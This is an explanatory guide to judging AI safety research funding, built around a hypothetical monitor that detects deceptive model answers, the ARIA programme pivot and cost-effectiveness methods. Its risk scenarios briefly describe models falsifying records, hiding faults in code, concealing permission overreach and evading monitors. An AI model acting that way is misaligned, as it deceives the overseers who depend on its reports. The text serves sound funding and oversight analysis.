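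The right to continue or stop is called a *real option*, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but no obligation, to buy something later. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 40% chance that a model's activations carry a usable sign of deception, and that if they do, the monitor programme is worth $25 million to the funder. If she commits the whole $12 million at the start, her expected gain is 0.4 × 25 − 12 = −$2 million, so she should refuse.

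But the team could find out in the first year, for $2 million. The funder would then pay the other $10 million only if the answer was yes, and her expected gain would be

−2 + 0.4 × (25 − 10) = $4 million.

The first year is useful even if its results are sometimes wrong. If they lead the funder to reject 10% of workable methods and continue with 20% of unworkable ones, the expected gain is still $2.2 million. If the funder would pay for the later years whatever the first year's results, the expected gain returns to −$2 million.

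The order of the stages also affects the expected cost. Suppose that interviews costing $100,000 would show whether any developer will allow the tool to read its activations, and that half of such projects fail at this point. The expected cost of both checks is $0.1 million + 0.5 × $2 million = $1.1 million if the team starts with the interviews, and about $2.04 million if it starts in the laboratory. Research teams often start in the laboratory because they enjoy that work and know how to do it.

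The Heilmeier questions are a good way to plan the gates. George Heilmeier, who ran the American defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, expected anyone proposing a programme to explain in plain language what they were trying to do, how people did it at present, what was new in their approach, and why it should work. They also had to explain who would care if it succeeded, what the risks were, how much it would cost, how long it would take, and what mid-term and final "exams" would show whether it was succeeding. The most useful answers for the monitor would be a named developer who would care about the result and exams that the team could fail.

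A *stopping rule* states in advance what result will end the work. For the monitor, the funder and the team might agree on these:

- Stop at month 6 if no developer will allow a trial.
- Stop at month 12 if the detector catches fewer than half of the deceptive answers from an unfamiliar model family, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones.
- Stop building the detector at any time if someone else's tool passes the same test, and spend the remaining money on reviewing.

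People find it hard to abandon work they have put years into, and money already spent can seem like a reason to spend more. With a written rule, they set the conditions for stopping before they have any work to defend. The rule will sometimes end a slow project that would have succeeded, so the funder may want to allow exceptions if somebody with no stake in the project approves them in writing.

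Rules work best when stopping is the default. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes such a rule. When a serious alert arrives during training, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the run if they can't. The article also reports that OpenAI set a much looser condition for its largest planned run, which it put on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment". Almost any encouraging result would meet that condition.

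InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports an OpenAI proposal for industry-wide capability thresholds, under which developers should prove they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each one. The first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the models, so a programme like the monitor's could supply evidence that decides whether training goes ahead. OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become dangerously capable without reaching the threshold meant to trigger a safeguards check.

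### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the British research agency ARIA, is an example of a funder changing course without a stopping rule. Its first director, David Dalrymple, set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). He objected that ordinary testing covers only the situations testers think of, and he wanted a mathematical guarantee for a whole range of situations. One such guarantee could be that an AI controller had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

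His solution was a "gatekeeper". People and AI systems would first write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, and a definition of harm. An AI system would then search for a proof that the grid's controller stayed within the limit. A simple program would check the proof, and the controller would go into use only if the proof passed.

The programme had three technical areas, each meant to answer a sceptic:

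| Technical area | The sceptic's objection | How ARIA would judge success |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Modelling language and proof checker | Nobody can define safety formally in the real world | Reuse by other teams and expert review for the theory; agreed requirements and user reviews for the software |
| 2. Specialised machine learning | Systems that meet such a definition could not compete | Benchmarks built by the teams working on applications |
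| 3. Applications | Nobody would use them | An organisation running one in practice |

This was a better start than most programmes make, because research could refute the objections and the people judging the machine learning would have been its users. After early feedback, Dalrymple also brought forward the work on users' needs, which he had planned to leave until last. Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, describes a first phase of the third area in which groups would study users' requirements, with two to four of them then advancing to much larger grants.

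By late 2025 ARIA was about to choose a team for the main phase of the second area. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the leading companies' models had exceeded his expectations for a year, both in his own judgement and on METR's measurements. He now expected many of the abilities he had planned to fund to "come online soon by default". He told colleagues he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple admits it had not occurred to him that he could abandon the process so close to the application deadline.

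That admission is the best argument for written stopping rules. ARIA had given him the freedom to stop, but he thought of using it only because of a chance remark. A rule such as "cancel the second area if general models can already find the proofs we need" would have required someone to check every few months, and might have spared applicants the work of preparing bids.

ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications in the physical world and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme, succeeded Dalrymple as director. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million meant for machine learning into the first area, building an open toolkit for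 proofs. The programme is due to end in 2027.

Judged by the iron triangle, the programme fails its original plan on scope, because nobody will deliver the specialised AI systems or the planned second phase of applications. It may still meet all three criteria if the evaluator uses the revised plan instead.

An expected-value judgement starts from the choice ARIA faced in November 2025, between continuing with specialised systems and doing more work on tools. Suppose (with invented figures) that the systems would have been worth £60 million if nobody else supplied them, and that £18 million of extra work on tools would be worth £20 million. If c is the chance that the systems' abilities would arrive anyway, continuing was worth £60 million × (1 − c). ARIA should therefore have continued if c was below two-thirds, and was right to stop if it was above. Continuing was worth £42 million if c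 was 0.3, for example, but only £9 million if it was 0.85. How well the earlier work had gone doesn't affect this comparison.

The true value of c may have been lower. Models had certainly improved quickly, but the evidence is weaker for the particular abilities ARIA needed. Ammann cites a model that rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks, but rebuilding a program is different from proving that a controller will keep a grid stable.

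A sceptic could reply that any failure can be relabelled a pivot. The 2024 plan did not say what progress elsewhere would make the second area unnecessary, and it raised the question of whether strong enough teams would apply. Outsiders cannot rule out that disappointing bids led to the decision. ARIA has also added reasons over time. In November 2025 it cited the speed of AI progress. It later wrote that events had disproved its hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available, which weakened the case for demonstrating a safer way to deploy such AI. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

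The new targets are easier to meet, too. In 2024 ARIA wanted to beat existing operations on performance and robustness, in a setting where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Its narrow definition of success is now "credible proof points" on systems that matter, and Ammann plans to keep recalibrating what counts as ambitious. Recalibrating is realistic in a fast-moving field, but it is hard for a programme to miss a target that it revises every year.

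ARIA's account is more credible because it stopped before awarding the money, gave a reason others could check, kept the original plan public and admitted that one of its hypotheses was false. Organisations hiding a failure seldom do all four. Given what ARIA knew at the time, ending the selection looks like a good decision. But it is not evidence that the programme is achieving its aim, because a funder can stop the wrong project promptly and then choose another wrong one.

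ARIA could still test its reasoning. For example, it could forecast that by the end of 2027 an unmodified commercial model, using the new toolkit, will prove that a grid controller has a stated safety property. If general models still can't do this by then, their developers will not have supplied the capability that ARIA decided not to fund.

### Portfolios and negative results

ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects are a small portfolio of risky research, and some will probably fail. It is tempting to judge such a portfolio by its hit rate, the share of projects that succeed. Compare two invented portfolios of ten projects that cost the same:

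| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success for each project | 80% | 10% |
| Value of each success | 2 | 40 |
| Expected hit rate | 80% | 10% |
| Expected value | 16 | 40 |

Portfolio B is worth two and a half times as much as portfolio A, although nine in ten of B's projects fail. A funder who rewarded managers for the share of their projects that succeed would get portfolios like A.

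Judging B by its total results can also mislead. If the projects are independent, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten fail, and a manager who chose well would look incompetent. Suppose instead that all ten projects need access to the activations of developers' models, that there is a 50% chance developers allow it, and that each project then has an independent 20% chance of success. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that all ten fail rises to 55%. The funder could reduce that risk by choosing some projects that don't need the access.

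A low hit rate can mean that a portfolio is ambitious or that its projects are bad. The funder can tell which over time by comparing results with the forecasts the manager made when choosing the projects. If the manager gave each of thirty independent projects a 10% chance of success, about three should succeed. With accurate forecasts, there is only about a 4% chance that none would, so if none does, the manager was probably too optimistic.

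Failed projects can also provide information, but the value of a negative result depends on how likely the study was to detect a real effect. In the earlier example, there was a 40% chance that activations carry a usable sign of deception. A strong study would find the sign 90% of the time if it existed and wrongly report one 5% of the time if it didn't. If it finds nothing, the probability that the sign exists falls to about 7%. The same result from a weaker study, which would find a real sign only 40% of the time, lowers it to about 30%.

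In the earlier example, paying $2 million for the first year is worthwhile if the probability of a usable sign is above about 13%. A negative result from the strong study should therefore stop other funders from paying for the same work, but a negative result from the weak study should not. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested treated weak negative results as strong.

A funder can give credit for a negative result if the team said in advance what would count as failure, the test would probably have detected success, and the team published enough detail for others to act on the result. If two other laboratories were each about to spend $2 million on the same question, publishing such a result could save them a total of $4 million. A team that runs out of time, or whose software never works, has learned little about the question and should not get the same credit.

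## Estimating risk reduction per dollar

Stage gates and stopping rules help a funder manage each project. To choose between projects, she may also want to know how much risk each dollar removes. An estimate of this has five steps:

1. Define the harm, with a threshold and a period.
2. Split it into scenarios specific enough for somebody to estimate.
3. Ask experts how likely each scenario is with the safeguard and without it.
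4. Combine the answers, carrying their uncertainty through to the result.
5. Divide the reduction in risk by the cost.

### Version B with ranges

Take version B of the monitor programme, which finished late but which most developers adopted. The harm might be at least $100 million of damage, within three years, from deception that a model's overseers missed. With invented figures, the experts might divide it like this:

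| Scenario | Probability without the monitor | Share removed where developers use it | Reduction where developers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model falsifies business or medical records | 0.8% | 40% | 0.32 points |
| A model hides faults in software it writes | 0.7% | 20% | 0.14 points |
| A model conceals that it has exceeded its permissions | 0.5% | 8% | 0.04 points |
| Total | 2.0% | 25% | 0.50 points |

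Adding the probabilities assumes that the scenarios rarely happen together. Multiplying the total by the probability of adoption (0.8) and the probability that no equivalent tool would have arrived anyway (0.5) gives 0.2 percentage points, as before. Version B cost $14.5 million, so it reduced risk by about 0.014 percentage points per $1 million, ignoring the effect of its delay.

Nobody knows any of these inputs exactly, so the experts should give ranges. Analysts usually combine ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each term, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. For a simple product, a formula can do the same job. Let f be the factor that separates a term's middle value from either end of its 90% range. Then

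(ln f for the result)² = the sum of (ln f)² over the terms.

This is exact if the terms are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With invented ranges for version B:

| Term | Middle value | 90% range | f | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, the risk | 2% | 0.4% to 10% | 5 | 69% |
| e, the share the monitor removes | 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.63 | 2.5 | 23% |
| 1 − c, the chance of no equivalent tool | 0.5 | 0.29 to 0.85 | 1.7 | 8% |
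| a, the probability of adoption | 0.8 | 0.70 to 0.92 | 1.15 | Under 1% |

The result has an f of 6.9, so the reduction is between 0.03 and 1.4 percentage points. Removing one percentage point of risk this way costs between about $10 million and $500 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from R, and the team can do little to reduce it. Knowing the adoption rate exactly would hardly change the range.

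The average reduction is about 0.4 points, twice the median, because results can exceed the median by much more than they can fall below it. The highest fifth of results accounts for more than 60% of the average. A funder who wants to maximise expected risk reduction should use the average, but it depends heavily on the cases where R is very large.

These figures also leave out x, the risk that the monitor itself adds. If false reassurance added 0.05 points, the programme would do more harm than good in about 12% of cases.

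Versions A and B are much easier to compare because they address the same threat with the same detector. R, e and c cancel out, so the comparison depends only on adoption and cost. If version A's probability of adoption is between 0.2 and 0.45, version B removes between 1.4 and 3.4 times as much risk per dollar as version A. The funder can be fairly confident that B is better without knowing how much risk either version removes.

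### Asking experts about cyber attacks

The research organisation SaferAI has tried this kind of calculation on the risk that AI adds to cybercrime. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies four quantities for each scenario: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage per successful attack. It estimates these first for attackers without useful help from AI, then for attackers with increasingly capable AI systems. A funder could use the same structure to compare the risk with and without a safeguard.

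The experts follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. This format is designed to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their answers, and the researchers combine the revised answers.

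*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because it could require 50 estimates from each person in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

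In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying these estimates together could make the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

The results suggested that the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The risk appeared to fall in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But part of the apparent fall occurred because they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which cut out high values and so lowered the average.

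Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first.

### Asking experts about safeguards

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round study of 24 risks, conducted in late 2025 with 272 experts. The experts estimated the probability that each risk they knew about would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For each risk, they gave one estimate assuming that organisations and governments carried on as before, and another assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

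| Risk | Carrying on as before | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

A funder could not divide the estimated fall of nearly ten percentage points by a cost, because the study did not specify the efforts behind it. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid anchoring the answers, and they acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies. They also describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

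The size of a fall in estimated risk is also hard to interpret. The experts may have thought the risk was easy to reduce, or their estimate may have fallen further only because it started higher. For the monitor programme, a funder would have to specify the tool, the developers and how reviewers would use it before asking anyone for a second probability.

### Why the answers are hard to check

Experts disagree about AI risk by much more than the factor of five assumed for R. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 1,321 AI researchers' estimates of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The median estimate was 5%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 0% to 70%.

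The language models in the study agreed much more closely, with the middle 90% of their answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because the models are trained on much of the same text. The typical estimate also rose with the model's price, from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. A funder who relied on simulated experts could therefore nearly double R by choosing a more expensive model.

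The way analysts combine the answers also causes problems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that most current models treat their terms as independent, although this is rarely justified. A model with ten terms has 45 pairs that could be related. In version B, for example, more capable AI systems might be both more dangerous and better at evading the monitor, which would make e low when R is high. A correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of R and e would reduce the average benefit from 0.4 to 0.3 percentage points.

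Estimates also cover only the scenarios that somebody thought to include, so many of them are lower bounds on the total risk. Adding scenarios and steps does not always improve an estimate, because each needs its own numbers, and a detailed model based on poor data can give a false sense of accuracy. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models on different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which safeguard reduces it most, and that may be enough for a decision.

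The evidence varies greatly by threat. Cybersecurity experts have decades of incident records. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on biological weapons have to rely more on reasoning about attacks that have not happened. Loss of control over an AI system has no comparable history, so some researchers use simulations. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies several factors to score how close a system is to conditions in which people could lose control of it. The score had a correlation of 0.57 with outcomes in contained simulations, so it accounted for about a third of their variation. It might help to rank systems, but it is not a probability, and real events may not resemble the simulations.

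Some checks on these estimates take little effort. SaferAI falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and asked a cybersecurity expert to review all 12. He objected to all three false ones. One reviewer is a tiny sample, but the test shows that an expert can catch serious errors in this field. Murray and colleagues also note that a numerical forecast can be visibly wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its users have good reason to revise it.

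For the monitor programme, drills can test the estimate of e, and installation records can test the estimate of a. The estimate of R will still rest mostly on judgement unless serious damage becomes common enough to count.

### Quality-adjusted research years

A programme that trains researchers may affect dozens of threats through work nobody has planned yet, so it has no single R or e. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published models that value such programmes in *quality-adjusted research years*, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field and at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which studies how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

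*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* calculates the expected QARYs from each participant like this:

The number of quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) is the product of a weight for the type of researcher, the researcher's ability, and a total over 60 years. That total adds up working time multiplied by relevance, productivity, a time discount and the chance that the researcher is still working in AI.

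A scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1. Each participant's value depends on their chance of reaching each kind of job. The programme's benefit is the expected number of quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) with it minus the expected number without it.

In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates who will graduate in two years and could then work for 58 years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. The programme would lead them to study adversarial robustness instead of a topic to which the centre gives no weight. Each therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Together they add 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

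The full model discounts the value of research by 20% for each year of delay, on the grounds that early work has more influence on a growing field. A year of research done eight years from now is worth about a sixth of a year done today. In the simple example, this discount alone cuts the result from 58 QARYs per $1 million to about 2.9.

The centre also modelled events for professional researchers. The main results were:

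| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for secondary school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Competition to detect hidden triggers in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
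| Workshop at a leading conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at a leading conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| For comparison: one talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The social event appears to be over 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship. It was cheap, and the modellers assume that it moved many researchers' later work very slightly towards topics the centre favoured. Such a small shift would be hard to detect in a follow-up survey. The modellers also warn that social events do not scale well, so the estimate is not a reason to spend $1 million on them.

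The comparison with a single scientist depends just as much on the weights. In the model, the scientist has ten times average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, so one year of work counts as 100 QARYs before the smaller adjustments. If a funder considered the two topics equally relevant, the result would fall from 170 QARYs per $1 million to 17.

The modellers call their assumptions first-pass guesses, most of them based on a short moment of thought, and say they had not discussed the figures for Atlas with its key organisers. The centre was also rating some of its own programmes, although one of them, MLSS, did badly.

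Critics could also reject the discount rate, because safety research may become more useful once people can study more advanced models. Later work would then deserve more weight. The rate makes little difference to most comparisons between student programmes, except those involving the student group, which comes first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

### From research years to risk

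Even if every input were correct, a QARY would measure the research effort that goes into reducing risk. A funder who wants to know the effect on risk needs another number:

risk reduction per dollar = QARYs per dollar × risk reduction per QARY.

The last term contains nearly everything that is hard to estimate, including whether anyone adopts the research. As an invented example, suppose one programme produces 300 QARYs per $1 million on a problem that other teams have a 95% chance of solving anyway, and another produces 50 on a neglected problem that other teams have a 40% chance of solving. Multiplying each figure by the chance that other teams fail gives 300 × 0.05 = 15 useful research years for the first programme and 50 × 0.6 = 30 for the second. The relevance weight could include this correction, but only if somebody estimates it for each topic.

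AI may also change what a year of human research is worth. The model includes work up to 60 years ahead. If AI systems automate much of AI research in the next few years, a student who graduates in 2030 may contribute little by running experiments but a good deal by choosing questions or checking results. The 2023 weights do not distinguish between these kinds of work.

QARYs are still useful for comparing programmes of the same kind. An organiser can find out within a year or two how many participants took research jobs and what they work on, long before she could learn anything about the risk.

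### Following up trainees

A simpler measure of a training programme is its cost per new researcher. This too depends on who answers the follow-up survey and what would have happened without the programme. Suppose a $300,000 course has 100 participants. Two years later, 60 reply to a survey, and 18 of those work in safety research.

| Assumption | New researchers | Cost per researcher |
|---|---|---|
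| People who did not reply did as well as those who did | 30 | $10,000 |
| Nobody who did not reply works in safety research | 18 | $16,700 |
| Only the six who say they needed the course count | 6 | $50,000 |

People who found research jobs are probably more willing to reply, so the true figure would likely lie between the first two rows if the course deserved credit for all of them. It does not, because many participants were already trying to enter the field. What they say they would have done without the course is weak evidence, as it is in a contribution analysis.

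Applicants whom the course narrowly rejected make a better comparison. If organisers traced 100 people in each group and found that 30% of participants and 20% of rejected applicants had become safety researchers, the course would have added about ten researchers, at $30,000 each. However, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 22 percentage points, so the course may have added nobody. The organisers may also have accepted the stronger applicants. They could avoid that bias by choosing among borderline applicants by lottery, and could narrow the interval by pooling several years' results.

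### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

GiveWell publishes cost-effectiveness estimates, often based on trials of the treatments it recommends. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone did the same for AI safety. He wanted statements, even if rough, such as "donating $10M to this org would reduce extinction risk" by a stated amount.

Michael Dickens replied that nobody could make such an estimate with anything close to GiveWell's rigour. Readers would disagree widely about the inputs, and changing them would radically change the result. He still thought such estimates were underrated and wanted people to put more work into them.

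Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, doubted that estimates of risk reduction per dollar would stay valid for long. She believed that one study GiveWell relies on had taken eight years from start to publication, while a line of AI safety research can go out of fashion within a few years. An organisation that works with one political party can lose most of its expected value after an election. Comparing AI safety with global health also requires a view on how much future people matter.

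Other obstacles are social. Austin, from the funding platform Manifund, said that few people have the skill to do this analysis and that publishing criticism is uncomfortable in a tight-knit field. He added that large funders have little incentive to publish their analyses, since they will get money either way. Longview Philanthropy replied that it does use cost-effectiveness estimates when advising people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. These estimates influence donations, but outsiders cannot easily check them. By April 2026 Manifund had published one analysis, on people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, and had no others in preparation.

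### Should the estimates guide funding?

The best argument for numerical estimates is that grantmakers already make the same judgements without them. When two people call the monitor programme "promising", one may have in mind a risk reduction of 0.01 percentage points and the other a reduction of 1 percentage point. If they wrote down a figure for each term in the estimate, they could see whether they disagree about the threat, the tool or its adoption, and perhaps which disagreement they could settle with a few phone calls. Murray and colleagues published their figures in the hope that other experts would identify exactly which ones they disputed.

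Opponents can reply that a number looks like a measurement even when it is mostly opinion. A donor who reads "0.2 percentage points" may forget that the range runs from 0.03 to 1.4. A team seeking money can also choose a high value of R that nobody can prove wrong.

Picking the highest estimate makes this worse. Suppose ten equally good programmes address different threats, and each estimate has an independent error as large as version B's. The highest estimate will typically be about six times too high. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. A funder can reduce it by moving extreme estimates towards the average for similar grants, but must decide how far to move them.

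Neel Nanda, another participant in Trazzi's discussion, suggested making each estimate conditional on stated assumptions. This would work well for version B, which removes about 0.003 percentage points of risk per $1 million if R is 0.4%, 0.014 if R is 2%, and 0.07 if R is 10%. Donors with different views of the threat could then use the same analysis, and the programme's team would have to defend only the terms it knows something about.

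How much weight an estimate deserves depends on which programmes the funder is comparing. If two programmes address the same threat, the largest uncertainty cancels out, and even rough numbers can show which is better. If they address different threats, and both estimates are as uncertain as version B's, one estimate would have to be about 15 times the other before the funder could be 95% sure that the programme with the higher estimate was better. When the gap is smaller, she will usually learn more by investigating who would use each result and who else is about to produce it than by refining the total.

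## Combining the measures and guarding against gaming

A funder who can't estimate risk reduction closely enough to choose between two programmes can still use other evidence, such as adoption figures, test results, forecasts and delivery records. These measures often conflict. For example, version B of the monitor programme has more users than version A, but the team delivered it late and over budget. To combine the measures, the funder can score each one from 0 to 100, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results.

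### Swing weights

Parnell and Trainor (2009) argue in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* that a measure's weight should reflect how far the measure can vary as well as how important it is, so the most important measure should not automatically get the largest weight. The National Academy of Sciences, which suggested this method for the American threat-reduction programme, gives the example of a car buyer. If she would consider any car with a safety rating from one to five stars, she might give safety a weight of 20%. If she would consider only five-star cars, safety gets a weight of zero because it no longer helps her choose, even though she cares about it as much as ever.

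To set *swing weights*, the funder first defines the worst and best level of each measure. She then imagines a programme at the worst level on all of them and asks which one she would most like to move to its best level. That swing gets 100 points, and she rates the others against it. Each weight is the measure's points divided by the total. With invented figures for the monitor a year after delivery:

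| Measure | A score of 0 means | A score of 100 means | Points | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Developers screen no important answers | They screen all of them | 100 | 0.50 | 10 | 80 |
| Independent tests | The tool passes none of an outside team's tests, including tests of speed | It passes all of them | 60 | 0.30 | 40 | 70 |
| Forecast accuracy | A Brier score of 0.25, the same as always answering 50% | A Brier score of 0 | 30 | 0.15 | 70 | 60 |
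| Delivery | The worst overrun the funder would accept | On time and within budget | 10 | 0.05 | 100 | 30 |

The totals are

A = 0.50 × 10 + 0.30 × 40 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.05 × 100 = 32.5

B = 0.50 × 80 + 0.30 × 70 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 30 = 71.5.

The weights apply only to these ranges. Suppose developers had already promised every programme under consideration that they would screen at least 80% of their important answers. Adoption could then vary only between 80% and 100%, a fifth of the original range. If each percentage point is worth the same, the adoption swing falls from 100 points to 20. The other swings still total 100 points, so adoption's weight falls from 0.50 to 20/120, or about 0.17.

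People will disagree about the weights, so the funder should try others:

| Adoption | Tests | Forecasts | Delivery | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 32.5 | 71.5 | B by 39 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 55 | 60 | B by 5 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 77.5 | 45.5 | A by 32 |

If the other three weights keep their original proportions, version A wins only when delivery gets more than about 39% of the total weight. Delivery would then outweigh adoption, so the funder would have to care more about avoiding an overrun than about whether a tool goes unused or screens every important answer. Few safety funders would defend that weighting, so the choice of B is fairly secure.

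Parnell and Trainor describe a way for a group to set the weights. Each person divides 100 points among the measures, those with unusual answers explain them, and the group votes again. If a disagreement remains, the analyst checks whether it would change the decision, and often it would not. The group should include people who would use the tool, and it should set the weights before anyone sees the results, so that members can't choose weights that favour the programme they already like.

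The zero on each scale is arbitrary, so only differences between totals are meaningful, as the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) explains. B's total is more than double A's, but that does not make B twice as good. The guide, written for British officials, also keeps cost out of the weights. The delivery row breaks that rule because it includes the budget. A stricter scorecard would score only the dates in that row and show the cost separately, leaving the funder to judge whether B's lead of roughly 39 points is worth another $2.6 million.

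### Minimum levels

Adding up scores lets a good result on one measure make up for a bad one on another. For example, developers might use a version C of the monitor, which passes only 10% of the outside tests, on all their important answers. If the team delivered it on time and scored 80 for its forecasts, its total would be 50 + 3 + 12 + 5 = 70, almost the same as B's, even though developers would be relying on a tool that hardly works. A tool that nobody uses could score 100 on everything except adoption and get a total of 50, well above version A's, without reducing risk at all.

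A scorecard's total is misleading here because it adds measures that depend on one another. A better test result matters more when more developers use the tool, and adoption may do harm when the tool is bad. The formula for risk reduction accounts for this by multiplying adoption by effectiveness.

Before adding up the scores, a funder can screen out the worst cases by setting a minimum for each critical measure and rejecting any programme that falls below one. With minimums of 30 for the tests and 5 for adoption, version C and the unused tool fail, and A and B pass.

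The minimum should be based on the level at which the tool becomes useless or dangerous, not on what teams usually achieve. A minimum also creates a new temptation to game the score. If it is set at 30, a team with a score of 29 has a lot to gain from one more point. A small test can't reliably distinguish 29 from 31, so the funder should decide in advance when a team near the minimum gets a second, larger test.

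### What rewards do to a measure

Once a grant depends on a score, the team has a reason to raise the score in the easiest way available. Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target, comes from a remark about monetary policy that the British economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. Around the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more people rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was supposed to track. Goodhart's law implies that a funder may lose information, and Campbell's law adds that she may also get worse research.

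The monitor team could raise its score without protecting anyone better in several ways:

- It could tune the detector to the outside team's tests until the results say little about other kinds of deception.
- It could define "important answers" to leave out the traffic that is hardest to screen.
- It could neglect work that does not appear on the scorecard, such as training reviewers.
- It could leave failed runs out of its records, or invent results.

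Only the last of these requires dishonesty. A conscientious team can accidentally tune a detector to a test by keeping each change that raises the score.

Schools provide some of the best evidence on how much gaming matters. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reported a randomised trial of 100 primary schools in rural Kenya, half of which joined a scheme that gave teachers prizes for their pupils' exam results. Pupils in those schools did better on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on other exams. Their teachers held more test-preparation sessions, but were absent as often as before and set no more homework.

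Some teachers go further and cheat. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) studied Chicago, where low test scores could put a school on probation. They looked for classes with sudden gains that did not last and suspiciously similar strings of answers, and estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. When the school system later retested more than 100 classrooms, scores fell sharply in the classes the method had flagged. Scores held up in randomly chosen classes and in classes with large gains but no suspicious answers.

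Rewards do not always spoil a measure. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper and colleagues, 2010) compared hospitals in England, which faced strict targets for waiting times, with those in Scotland. It found that waits in England fell, with no sign that hospitals had neglected other care or discharged patients in worse health. One likely reason is that a shorter wait benefits patients directly, whereas an exam score is only a proxy for learning.

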